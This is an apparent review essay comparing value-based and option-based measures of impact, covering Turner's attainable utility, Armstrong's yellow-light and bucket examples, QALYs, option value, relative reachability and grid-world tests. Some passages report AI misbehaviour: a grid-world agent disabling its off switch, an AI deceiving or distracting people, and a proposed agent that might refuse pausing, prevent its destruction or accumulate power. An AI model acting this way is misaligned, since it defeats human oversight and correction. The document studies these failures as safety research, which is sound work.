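But impact could still be about the state of the world. Suppose impact is the difference in value between two states. During the crisis, Turner was unsure how good any state was, so he was unsure about any difference in value. The bonus felt normal because its value depends on having another $20,000 to spend, not on what money consists of. This definition explains both experiences while still measuring impact by the state of the world, as judged by what people value.

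Turner replies to this sort of view by comparing the world to a calculator. A calculator's state determines its output, but the calculation isn't about the calculator. Similarly, he argues, the state of the world determines how well we can get what we want, but our sense of impact isn't about that state. The comparison has a weakness, because arithmetic is about numbers, while people mostly value things in the world, such as a friend being alive.

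An older account of these crises also fits the simpler view. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is defined in terms of its ontology. If the agent adopts a new ontology, the goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent can't plan until it resolves this. On this account, the goal was always about states of the world, and the agent needs to work out what the goal means in the new ontology.

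Kaj Sotala, commenting on Turner's argument, gave an example of people doing this. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. Nobody needed a more precise rule until there were aeroplanes, which could have been trespassing on every property they crossed. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests people settled the question by going back to what they already valued. A plane high overhead did the landowner no harm, and flying would have been nearly impossible if pilots had needed every landowner's permission.

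Turner's evidence is also thin, since it consists of one remembered crisis and a prediction about how readers will feel. And a person's sense of impact can be mistaken. If a friend had died during his crisis, Turner might have been unsure whether it mattered, but the death would have been just as bad for the friend. This doesn't refute his theory, which he describes as an account of why people find things impactful, but the theory needs more argument before it can serve as a standard for judging impact.

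### The yellow light

*Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* (Armstrong, 2019), a blog post, argues that we can't avoid choosing whose values count by treating all possible values equally.

Armstrong imagines scientists who announce that they have built a low-impact AI with only four possible outputs. The first turns on a green light and the second turns on a red light. The third either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light, and the scientists can't remember which. The fourth turns on a blue light.

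Whether the AI has a low impact depends on the *utility function*, the rule that scores how good each outcome is. Intuitively, its impact is low only if the third output is the light. But Armstrong makes up a function that gives +100 if no yellow light comes on in the room during a certain hour, and otherwise a negative number whose size is 1 followed by ten billion zeros. By this function, turning on the yellow light is a catastrophe, while starting a nuclear war makes no difference because the score is still 100.

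The function is ridiculous, but it is a possible utility function, so a measure that treats all utility functions equally has to include it. Averaging over them doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each utility function gives each of three outcomes (nothing happens, the war, the yellow light) a random number between 0 and 1. On average, the war's number differs from that of nothing happening by ⅓, and so does the yellow light's, because the method treats the two outcomes in the same way. Using the largest difference that any function gives is no better, since for any change, there is a utility function that makes it look as bad as possible.

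This rules out neutral measures of how good the outcomes are. One commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that the argument doesn't directly apply to attainable utility, because a war can make many different goals harder to achieve.

Armstrong also gives less artificial examples. Someone who puts great weight on getting results soon would see an AI that delays improving the world as letting thousands of people die in agony. Every action changes something irreversibly, so a measure that penalizes irreversible changes has to exclude most of them. A designer who wants the AI to protect vases but not the convection currents in the air has already decided that vases matter more.

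Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, questioned in the comments how much certainty Armstrong was asking for. Theorems about all possible cases often show that no method can always succeed, yet people find methods that work well in practice. Shah mentioned research on programming languages, where no tool can correctly answer every question about what any program will do, but programmers still use tools that find many of their mistakes. He thought an AI that had learned to describe the world sensibly would probably not take the yellow-light function seriously.

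Armstrong answered that this was his point, since someone has to say which utility functions are reasonable. Shah thought people could reason about this informally, without a definition, and still be justifiably confident of good outcomes. But he was mainly defending other ideas, such as *corrigibility*, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. His worry about impact measures was similar to Armstrong's, that they would either fail to prevent catastrophes or stop the AI from doing anything useful.

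Armstrong seems to be right that a measure can't be neutral, because people who exclude the yellow-light function informally are still making a value judgment. Shah may be right that they don't need to write a precise definition first.

Armstrong doesn't think a designer needs a complete theory of human values. People disagree a great deal about morality, but much less about what a low-impact AI should avoid. Almost everyone, whatever their politics or culture, would tell it not to smash vases needlessly and to ignore convection currents.

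Issa Rice raised a related problem in a comment on Turner's argument. An AI would need to know a lot about human values to work out its impact on people, and it wasn't clear what the impact measure would add once the AI knew that much. Matthew Barnett replied that mistakes about values may do less damage in an impact measure than in a goal. Suppose an AI gives works of art half the weight they deserve. If its goal is to maximize value, it may sacrifice many paintings for something less important. If it uses the same values only to limit its side effects, half the proper penalty may still be enough to stop it from burning down a gallery.

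### Putting numbers on value

Public bodies need figures for value even though philosophers haven't agreed on a theory of it. NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service in England, measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). These combine how long people live with how good their health is. A year in full health counts as 1, so a treatment that raises someone's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years gains them one QALY. NICE's usual cost limit is £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained.

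The United States often uses willingness to pay instead. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental guidance* (2021) starts from what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The department uses that figure for 2025.

We can apply both methods to the 2 mmHg fall in blood pressure. Take a population in which it prevents 1,000 major cardiovascular events a year, and suppose that 200 of these would have been fatal and that each event costs three QALYs on average. (The 200 and the three are invented.)

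- QALYs: 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 QALYs, worth £75 million to £105 million at NICE's prices
- Willingness to pay: 200 × $14.2 million = $2.84 billion, counting only the deaths

The second figure is roughly twenty or thirty times the first, although the change in health is the same. NICE's limit should reflect what else the health service could do with its money, while the American figure reflects what people would give up to be safer. Either method can help compare two projects, but it would be a mistake to value one project's QALYs at NICE's limit and the other project by willingness to pay.

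Monetary measures also reflect things other than value. A rich person will usually pay more than a poor one for the same reduction in risk. The Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $9.1 million for 2012 and has raised that figure since because prices and real incomes have risen, not because death has become worse.

### When people disagree

Even official bodies change their minds about value. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value preventing a child's death twice as highly as preventing an adult's, at up to about $26 million. It withdrew this policy in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. NICE will pay £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments for extremely rare diseases, partly because they are hard to develop and test.

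Politics also affects NICE's cost-effectiveness limit. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reports that the government raised the limit alongside that deal, the first formal increase since NICE began in 1999. The old range was £20,000 to £30,000.

These disagreements matter most when a decision is close. A safer cot that costs $20 million for each infant death it prevents is worth the money if we value preventing a death at $26 million, but not if we value it at $13 million. Under either figure, though, a nuclear war matters more than a beach of rearranged sand. Only values that nobody holds, like those of the yellow-light function, would reverse that ranking.

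Some disagreements may be impossible to resolve with a better formula. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley discusses ethicists' proofs that certain widely shared intuitions about what makes an outcome good can't all be true together. He suggests that machines should work with uncertain objectives rather than a single exact one. One way is to rank one event above another only if it is better under every acceptable set of values. This leaves some pairs unranked, which seems better than inventing a precise answer.

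### When values are unknown or mistaken

A slave owner who gave no weight to the suffering of slaves might have thought that selling a child away from her mother had almost no impact. He would have been wrong. We can judge impact by value and still conclude this, as long as "value" means what is actually good or bad, not what somebody believes is at the time.

People applying the standard can rely only on their beliefs about what is valuable, but they can allow for mistakes in those beliefs as they allow for uncertainty about facts. Suppose a fishing method causes pain to a million fish. If there is a 10% chance that this matters morally, and each fish's pain would then count as a thousandth of a unit of harm, the expected harm is 100 units (0.1 × 1,000,000 × 0.001). The figures would be very rough, but giving the fish no weight would amount to being certain that their pain doesn't matter.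 People who expect to learn more about what is valuable also have a reason to keep their options open.

A harder problem is that people can value things that don't exist. In another comment on Turner's argument, John Wentworth considers someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. If we measure impact by how good that person thinks things are, an AI can produce a large benefit just by convincing them that the ghosts are happy. Turner accepts the point and adds a worse case, in which a driver is about to realise that his car is heading for a cliff. A clever AI could distract him so that he doesn't lower his estimate of his prospects.

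Measuring value by people's current beliefs would reward deception, so it is safer to ask what they would want if they knew the facts. For example, someone who learned that there are no ghosts might still want the dead to be treated with respect. Some uncertainty remains, since we may not know what a better-informed person would want.

### When good and bad cancel

Suppose a government builds a dam. Ten thousand people lose their homes, which makes each 10 units worse off. Another ten thousand get electricity for the first time, which makes each 10 units better off. The total difference in value is zero, the same as for moving a pebble on an empty beach, although the dam has transformed twenty thousand lives. Kahane's definition gives the same result, because he measures importance by the overall balance of good and bad.

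Lovett and Riedener (2019), in *On Keeping Things in Proportion*, define a thing's importance as the most that anyone may fittingly care about it. This depends on its *normative mass*, which adds joy and suffering together instead of subtracting one from the other. A long marriage with plenty of both therefore has more normative mass than a short fling with little of either. They also divide by the normative mass of the whole universe, so saving one person from famine is less important in a world where millions are starving. Within any one world, this division doesn't change which of two things is more important.

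We can similarly add up the dam's gains and losses without their signs. The gross impact is then 200,000 units, while the net impact is still zero. The net figure helps us decide whether the dam is worth building, and the gross figure shows how much is at stake and why the government should think about compensating the people who lose their homes.

The gross figure depends on which gains and losses we allow to cancel. Most people would let a vaccine's protection offset the sore arm it gives the same person, but wouldn't let one family's new electricity offset the loss of another family's home. We get this result if we cancel gains and losses within each person's life but not between people. This is an ethical choice, and it assumes that a benefit to one person doesn't make up for a loss to another.

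A measure of gross impact must also not count every sneeze as a major change. Adding up changes in what each person could expect avoids this, because nobody can tell whom a sneeze will help or harm. The chemical in the reservoir still counts, since it slightly worsens the prospects of everyone who drinks the water.

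## Should impact be judged by its effect on future options?

A government that judges a dam by value has to know what the flooded valley was worth, which it may not learn for decades if, say, nobody has studied the plants there. The options standard is instead based on how a change affects what people (or other agents) can still do afterwards. If engineers could later take the dam down and get the same valley back, building it would remove few options. If the flood destroyed the valley for good, a dam of the same size would remove many more.

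Economists can put a price on this difference. They call it *option value*, the extra worth of keeping a choice open when the person choosing may learn more later.

### A valley that may be dammed

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, introduced the idea that people who expect to learn more have an extra reason not to do something irreversible. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version, which has two periods. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second, and at the start of the second everyone learns what the undeveloped land is worth.

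Here is an example with invented figures, in millions of pounds.

| | Worth this period | Worth next period |
|---|---|---|
| Dam | 20 | 70 |
| Valley left alone | 10 | 120 (40% chance) or 20 (60% chance) |

On average, the valley is worth 60 next period (0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 20), which is less than the dam. Suppose a botanical survey will reveal the true figure before next period begins. The government has three plans to compare:

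- Build now: 20 + 70 = 90
- Wait, but ignore the survey and build next period: 10 + 70 = 80
- Wait, then choose after reading the survey: 10 + (0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 70) = 100

A government that forgot about the survey would build now, because 90 is more than 80. One that remembered it would wait. The option value is the difference between the last two plans:

option value = E[max(dam, valley)] − max(E[dam], E[valley]) = 90 − 70 = 20

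E stands for the expected value, and "max" picks the larger of two values. In the first term the government learns the facts and then chooses, while in the second it chooses using only averages. The result can't be negative, because a government that has read the survey is free to ignore it. It also doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced uncertain benefits with their averages.

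Option value doesn't always justify waiting. In the example, waiting costs 10, because the dam would earn 20 this period and the valley is worth only 10. If the dam earned 35 this period, waiting would cost 25, and the government should build now despite losing an option worth 20. There is also no option value if the survey can't change the decision, for instance if it could only show that the valley was worth 65 or 50. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay gains nothing if no further information can resolve the uncertainty. (The chapter measures the gain from waiting against the best decision available today, which here makes it 10 instead of 20.)

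If engineers could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, the government should build at once. It would earn 20 this period and still be able to choose after the survey, for a total of 110. The dam would be the same size and flood the same land.

Estimates of how much option value matters in practice are scarce and don't agree. The OECD reports that Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that option value justified keeping more forest in Costa Rica, but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. They estimated that people would pay over 75% less if they had to give up the chance to wait a year and learn more, though only 158 people took part.

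The aim of keeping options open can also be a reason both to wait and to act. Money spent on cutting carbon emissions may be impossible to recover, which is a reason to wait for better science, but some of the warming that happens in the meantime is irreversible too.

### Is anything reversible?

The valley example assumes that we know which changes are irreversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein questions this in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), writing that "because time is linear, any loss is, in a sense, irreversible." Someone who breaks a mug can buy another, but can't recover the original or the time spent replacing it.

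If every change is irreversible, calling a change irreversible doesn't help us judge its impact. Sunstein therefore distinguishes two narrower meanings. One is the loss of flexibility that economists measure as option value. The other is the loss of something so distinctive that nothing else makes up for it, such as a species. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018), he adds that a loss may be irreparable even when people can do something about it, if that "is not enough".

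Someone has to decide how much recovery is enough to count as reversing a change. The OECD gives the example of a primary forest that farmers have cleared. A new forest on the same land might look just like the old one but have different ecological features, so a walker might think the forest had come back while a botanist might not.

### Measuring reachability

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares several formulas for an impact penalty that a designer could use to make an artificial agent keep options open. A flat ban on irreversible actions would be too strict, because an agent that had to leave every egg intact could never make an omelette. A penalty allows the agent to break eggs when the reward for the omelette is large enough.

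The formulas start from *reachability*, which means whether, or how quickly, an agent can get from one state to another:

R(x; y) = the largest possible value of E[γᴺ]

- *x* is the state the agent is in, and *y* is the state it might want to reach.
- *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get there. If it never arrives, γᴺ counts as 0.
- γ is a number above 0 and up to 1 that makes slow routes count for less.
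- "Largest possible" means that the agent follows the best available plan for reaching *y*.

If γ is 0.9 and the agent can certainly reach a state in three steps, that state's reachability is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If γ is 1, delay doesn't lower reachability, which is then the agent's best chance of ever reaching the state.

The simplest measure of impact based on this is *unreachability*. Writing *b* for the baseline state and *x* for the actual one:

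unreachability = 1 − R(x; b)

When γ is 1, this measure is 0 if the agent can return to the baseline with certainty, and 1 if it can't return at all. Shuffling the sand on a beach scores 0 as long as the agent could put every grain back.

Krakovna and colleagues object that the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Either way the baseline is out of reach and the score is 1, so an agent that had to break one vase would have no reason to spare the others. They propose *relative reachability*, which looks at every state the agent might want to reach:

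relative reachability = average over all states *s* of max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

For each state, this measure calculates how much harder that state is to reach from the actual situation than from the baseline. States that have become easier to reach count as zero, so they can't cancel the losses.

### Breaking vases

Suppose a room contains *n* vases, each either intact or permanently broken. In the baseline state all are intact, γ is 1, and the agent can break any of the vases. From the baseline, the agent can reach all 2ⁿ possible states, one for each combination of broken and intact vases.

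Once it has broken *k* particular vases, it can reach only the states in which those *k* are broken. The other vases can still be in any combination, so 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ states remain. With three vases there are eight states, and breaking one vase leaves four. The share of states lost is:

relative reachability = (2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ) / 2ⁿ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
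| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 1 | Just under 1 |

Relative reachability only partly solves the problem. Its penalty for breaking a hundred vases is clearly larger than for breaking one, but barely larger than for breaking ten, because each broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. An agent that had already broken ten would have almost no reason to be careful with the other ninety.

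### A pebble and a city

The vase calculation also works for other items. Suppose the room is a whole country and one of the items is a worthless pebble, which is either whole or permanently crushed. Crushing it makes half of all states unreachable, so it scores 0.5. If a city is also a single item, either standing or permanently destroyed, destroying it also scores 0.5.

One reply is that a city is many items. If the description lists a million buildings separately, destroying them all scores 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is almost exactly 1. But a pebble contains many mineral grains, and a description that listed the bonds between them would give a crushed pebble a score near 1 too. As with the grains of sand and the launch switch, the ranking depends on how finely the designer describes each thing.

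The stars that nobody can reach cause a similar problem. Suppose the description includes two possible arrangements of the stars, and some natural process changes one into the other. Every state with the old arrangement is now out of reach, so the change can score 0.5, like the broken vase. This problem, at least, can be solved without a value judgment, by leaving out anything that can't affect agents and that agents can't affect.

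The pebble problem has no such easy solution. Krakovna and colleagues accept that people often care much more about being able to reach some states than others. They suggest giving each state a weight, which an agent could learn from human feedback. These weights would rank the city above the pebble, but only because people had told the agent that cities matter.

### Counting options as a measure of freedom

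Economists who tried to measure freedom of choice had already run into the same difficulty. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) looked for a way to rank menus, meaning sets of available options, by how much freedom they give the person choosing. They started from three principles that seem hard to deny:

- A menu with one option gives no freedom of choice, so all such menus rank equally.
- Two different options give more freedom than either of them alone.
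- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

If people in one village can only walk to work and people in another can only take the bus, the two menus rank equally by the first principle. If both villages then get a train, the menus still rank equally by the last principle. Repeating this step shows that menus of the same length give equal freedom and that a longer menu always gives more. Pattanaik and Xu proved that the three principles force us to rank menus by counting the options, a method they call "naive". By that method, someone choosing among twelve brands of bottled water has more freedom than someone choosing among eleven careers.

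The economist Amartya Sen objected that options differ in worth. In his view, what matters is people's real freedom to live in ways they value and have reason to value, and twelve brands of water add little to that. But worth is hard to combine with a count of options. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* examines Sen's suggestion that a person's preferences should supplement a ranking of menus by the freedom they offer. It proves that the combined ranking is fully consistent only when the person's preferences already favour menus with more freedom. Otherwise, menu A can tie with B, and B with C, even though A ranks above C.

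Another approach, judging a menu only by its best option, ignores the freedom that a wider choice gives. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010), a review of this research, gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. Under this approach, it makes no difference whether she picks engineering from a wide range of careers or has no other choice, yet most people would say she is freer in the first case.

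Foster also describes an approach that gives the other careers some value without counting them. If Jill is unsure what she will want and might prefer teaching, having teaching on the menu is worth something to her. Kenneth Arrow, the co-author of the 1974 article, later suggested giving each of her possible preferences a probability and averaging the value of the best option on the menu under each. The first term of the option value formula does the same for the valley, by averaging the value of the best choice over everything the survey might reveal.

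Arrow's average can distinguish a choice of careers from a choice of bottled waters, because few of the preferences that Jill might have depend on the brand of her water. But it does so only if we know something about her possible preferences. Foster notes that when every logically possible preference is equally likely, Arrow's measure can reduce to counting options. Suppose there are 100 possible options and Jill will want exactly one of them, with each equally likely. A menu with *m* options then satisfies her with probability *m*/100, whatever the options are.

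### Many goals instead of one

Turner's proposal for artificial agents has almost the same structure as Arrow's. His measure uses attainable utility, the agent's ability to achieve a given goal. Krakovna and colleagues write it like this:

impact = average over goals *r* of | V_r(b) − V_r(x) |

V_r(b) is the most reward the agent could expect under goal *r* starting from the baseline, and V_r(x) is the most it could expect starting from the actual state. Later rewards count for less.

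This measure can rank the city above the pebble without anyone assigning a weight to cities. Suppose there are 1,000 goals, and from the baseline the agent could fully achieve each one, scoring 1. Crushing the pebble ruins the single goal that requires it, which gives an impact of 0.001. Losing the city halves the agent's success at 600 goals, because they need its hospitals, factories or port. That gives an impact of 0.3, or 300 times as much. The city scores higher because it is useful for so many goals, including ones that have nothing to do with cities.

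The result still depends on the list of goals. If there is one goal for reaching each complete state of the world, the measure is roughly the same as relative reachability, and the pebble and the city can again get the same score. In the vase example, if there are 100 goals, each to have one particular vase intact, breaking *k* vases has an impact of *k*/100. Breaking ten is now ten times as bad as breaking one, although the vases and the damage are the same as before.

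The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains in ability count as impact too. Turner wants this because an agent that gathers money or computers for a harmless task becomes able to do many other things. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that the penalty can also discourage improvements that people would want. If the measure counted only losses, the agent would be freer to make such improvements, but also to gather power.

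### The bucket of water

Armstrong, who devised the yellow-light example, argued that the list of goals has to come from human values. He imagined a robot whose quickest route runs through a shallow pool. A bucket at the edge holds water with a slightly different mixture of salts from the pool's. If the robot runs straight ahead, it will knock the bucket's water into the pool.

Whether the robot can reverse this depends on what people care about. If they want only the right quantity of water, it can dip the bucket back in. Restoring the exact balance of salts would take a lot of work, and recovering the same molecules would be impossible. Armstrong describes three situations:

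- It is an ordinary bucket of water.
- Somebody has carefully balanced the salts for an industrial process.
- It is the water from the last bath that someone's adored husband took before he died.

Armstrong doesn't think the robot can solve the problem by always walking around the bucket. Nearly everything an agent does causes some large, permanent loss according to some possible goal, so an agent that avoided all such losses would do nothing. The robot has to be willing to kick the bucket when that is useful and nobody cares about the water, and both conditions depend on what people value.

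Turner replied that Armstrong had misunderstood the aim. He agreed that it would be very hard for an agent to work out what would disturb people least, but said his measure doesn't require this. He said the robot would walk around the bucket because kicking it over would slightly change how well it could achieve most goals. Turner cared about whether the agent takes away people's power to get what they want, not whether it could restore particular molecules. If it leaves that power alone, people can correct its smaller mistakes, such as kicking over a bucket.

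Another participant in the discussion gave an argument that supports Turner's position on the industrial water. If a mixture of salts is expensive to replace, losing it sets back every goal that requires it by roughly the cost of making more. A mixture with many uses also matters to more goals. The penalty for losing the industrial water would therefore be higher than for losing ordinary water, even though nobody had told the robot what people wanted.

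Krakovna thought that discussing molecules and reversibility distracted from Armstrong's main point, that a measure using no information about human preferences will give the same penalty whether or not the water has sentimental value. But she didn't think this was fatal, because an impact measure can use some information about human values, as long as it needs less than an agent would need to learn everything people want. Armstrong said he fully agreed.

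The argument about how hard things are to replace seems right for the industrial water, and it explains why a measure based on arbitrary goals can capture so much of an action's impact. Goals as different as making medicine and building ships need many of the same things, so damage to those things shows up whichever goals the designer chooses. The argument doesn't help with the bath water, which has no use and is physically much like any other water. The bath water matters only because of one person's grief, and no list of goals will reflect that unless somebody includes it.

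Turner could accept this and say that his measure is supposed to prevent catastrophes, not every sad loss. That is a reasonable aim, but he would have to give up the claim to measure impact in general. His reply also works only if the goals on the list are things people might plausibly want. If a designer listed a billion goals about the positions of individual sand grains, and none that needed food or shelter, the agent would be careful only with sand.

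### Preserving people's power

Turner's measure has another gap because it is based on what the agent could achieve, and people are supposed to benefit indirectly. An agent could keep all its own options open while closing other people's, for example by locking a door to which it has the only key.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure people's options directly. Their agent has no task of its own and doesn't try to find out what anyone actually wants. Its only objective is to increase human power over the long term and to share it fairly. For each person, it considers a wide range of possible goals and estimates the chance that the person would achieve each one, with less credit for goals that take longer. It uses a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes. The person's power is then:

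power = log₂ of the sum over goals of Cᶻ

*C* is the discounted chance of achieving a goal. The exponent *z* is above 1, so that one reliable option counts for more than two doubtful ones. If the person is certain to achieve whichever of *k* goals they pick, their power is log₂ *k*, which is 1 for two goals and 3 for eight.

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to those with the least power. In its mildest whole-number setting, and with only certain goals, it comes to:

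total power = −log₂ of the sum over people of (1 / number of options)

Suppose Ann has eight options and Ben has two. The total is −log₂(1/8 + 1/2), or about 0.68. Doubling Ann's options to sixteen raises it to 0.83, while giving each of them four instead raises it to 1. Heitzig and Potham prove that at one stricter setting, if eight people have two options each, no gain by the other seven could make up for leaving the eighth with only one.

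Some of the behaviour they predict is attractive. The agent would ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order, in case the person gave it by mistake. It wouldn't offer people so many choices that they became confused. It would also make binding promises, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

They also acknowledge drawbacks. Their agent might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped everyone cooperate. It would usually let people pause it, but might refuse if they relied on it too heavily, and it would probably stop them from destroying it. It might also gain more power than the people it was helping, for instance if it reported research results that only it could understand. In very large populations, the designers would have to decide who counts as human.

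Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that all these effects are undesirable, since they happen only when they increase total human power. This is limited reassurance, because the agent uses its own model to judge what increases people's power, and Heitzig and Potham expect their formula to miss some important aspects of power. They therefore don't want the agent to maximise it fully. They also worry that a faulty model could lead the agent into wishful thinking, and they ask independent researchers to look for ways the approach could go wrong. The paper reports no experiments and leaves tests to later work.

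Their formula also treats all the goals on its list alike, so Sen's objection applies to it. Whoever chooses the list decides whether twelve brands of water count as twelve goals or one. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the list from what language models have learned from text about human goals in general. The agent would then not have to guess what any particular person wants, but the list would still reflect what people in general tend to want. They also suggest a compromise where the agent starts without any view of people's goals and gradually gives more weight to the more likely ones.

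### A rival to value, or a way to protect it?

If freedom is good in itself, then closing an option is a loss even when nobody would ever have taken it. Jill loses something when every career except her favourite disappears. The options standard need not be a rival to the value standard, because someone who judges impact by value can include freedom among the things that are valuable, along with health and friendship. They would then need to decide how much freedom is worth compared with those other things, and they couldn't work that out by counting options.

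Harms that leave people's options unchanged are a stronger challenge. Suppose an agent causes someone extreme pain for an hour, after which the person recovers completely and remembers nothing. They can still do everything they could before, so a measure based on their later options would show almost no impact. In a discussion of Turner's proposal, one participant raised the goal of never causing an instance of extreme suffering. Turner answered that his measure is meant to ensure that people can recover from whatever goes wrong. He also expected people to switch off an agent that did such things, which would reduce what it could achieve and so count against the action. But the hour of pain would be terrible even if nobody found out about it, and its effect on the person's options doesn't explain why.

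The options standard works better as a way to protect value when nobody is sure what is valuable. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applies this to nature. Uncertainty about what people will want in future can be a powerful reason to conserve things they may care about. Under certain conditions, this uncertainty has the same effect as lowering the discount rate, which sets how much less we count future benefits than present ones.

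It is reasonable to judge some changes by their effect on future options, even though this method needs a few assumptions about value. A government can know that people will probably want clean water, working hospitals and a stable climate without knowing what they will think of a particular valley. It can protect things that are useful for many goals while it waits to learn more about what people's goals are.

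The two standards can disagree once the government has learned enough. Suppose the survey shows that the valley is worth only 20 and the dam 70, and nothing is left to find out. Building the dam would still close an option permanently, so relative reachability would still count it as a loss. But the option would no longer have the kind of value that Arrow and Fisher described, so the government should build unless it has some other reason to keep the valley.

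## How well do option-based measures work in tests and in software agents?

An agent that loses reward for closing off options should avoid damage that nobody specifically told it to avoid. Researchers first tested this in grid worlds, simulated rooms of a few squares where an agent moves one square at a time. Later tests involve language models that edit code, change bookings and send money through software tools.

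### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and colleagues compared several impact penalties in three small grid worlds. In the first, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner, and the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps by going around the dish or by knocking it off the belt. In the second, a belt carries a vase towards a drop, and the agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. In the third, a box stands in the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, while a slightly longer route pushes it to one side, where the agent can still move it.

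They combined three measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility) with three baselines. The baselines were the starting state, the state if the agent had done nothing throughout, and the state if it had skipped only its latest action, which is called *stepwise inaction*. Some damage happens only after the action that causes it, as when an agent puts a vase on a moving belt and the vase later breaks. To account for this, the program compared what would follow with and without the latest action if the agent then did nothing more.

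Each agent had 10,000 attempts to learn, and the results are averages over 20 repetitions. The table shows the results for the version of relative reachability that gives less weight to slow routes.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | Takes the dish away from the diner | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Doing nothing throughout | Succeeds | Puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks | Succeeds |
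| Skipping the latest action | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The sushi failure is the interference problem from the marsh example. Once the diner eats the dish, nobody can get it back, so the agent reduces its penalty by preventing the meal. The vase failure is the offsetting problem. The vase would break if the agent did nothing, so after collecting its 50 points, the agent lets it break to move closer to the baseline. This failure disappeared when speed didn't matter and only losses counted. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so it then incurred no penalty for the agent to offset.

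Attainable utility gave mostly the same results. Unreachability failed in the box world with every baseline. Pushing the box in either direction makes the original arrangement impossible to restore, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the wrong side of it. Both routes therefore got the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter one. Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting baseline, but only because the moving belt made the starting state unreachable whatever the agent did. The penalty was always at its maximum, so it didn't affect the agent's choice.

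These worlds are better for finding bad penalties than for showing that good ones are useful. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. It needed a penalty to behave well only in the box world, where it scored 0.

For each penalty, the experimenters tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that gave the best behaviour, according to a score that represented what the designer really wanted. A real designer would not have this score, so the results show that a suitable weight exists, but not that anyone could find it in practice. The exact calculation is also impractical in larger worlds, because it compares every pair of states. Twenty items with two possible positions each produce about a trillion pairs.

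A fourth world tested whether the agent would disable its off switch, which would otherwise stop it before it reached the goal. With a baseline of doing nothing throughout, the agent disabled the switch under both relative reachability and attainable utility if they counted only losses, but left it alone if they also counted gains. This supports Turner's decision to count gains in ability as impact, though Krakovna and colleagues warn that the result didn't hold in another grid world where interruption worked differently.

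### From random goals to a larger game

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli ran their own tests of attainable utility in similar small grid worlds (*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, 2020). They generated the agent's list of goals at random, so the list contained no information about what people cared about. With the penalty, the agent still acted cautiously and completed its task. This fits the argument that very different goals depend on many of the same things. For example, a box stuck in a corner is an obstacle to every goal that needs it somewhere else.

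*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved the test to SafeLife, a much larger game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells in a grid live or die according to their neighbours, so disturbing one cell can alter a whole pattern. The agent had to do tasks such as building patterns without wrecking others nearby. It needed only a single randomly generated goal to complete its tasks and avoid many of the side effects, with a modest loss in performance. This largely resolves the worry about trillions of pairs, although SafeLife is still a game with simple, fixed rules.

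Lindner and colleagues list problems that remain despite success in such games. One is that doing nothing can be dangerous, as when nobody steers a car round a bend. Krakovna and colleagues add that an agent driving the car would get no stepwise penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because the car would crash and the coffee would spill anyway if the agent did nothing. A designer could use a safer baseline, such as following the road, but would have to work out a new one for each task.

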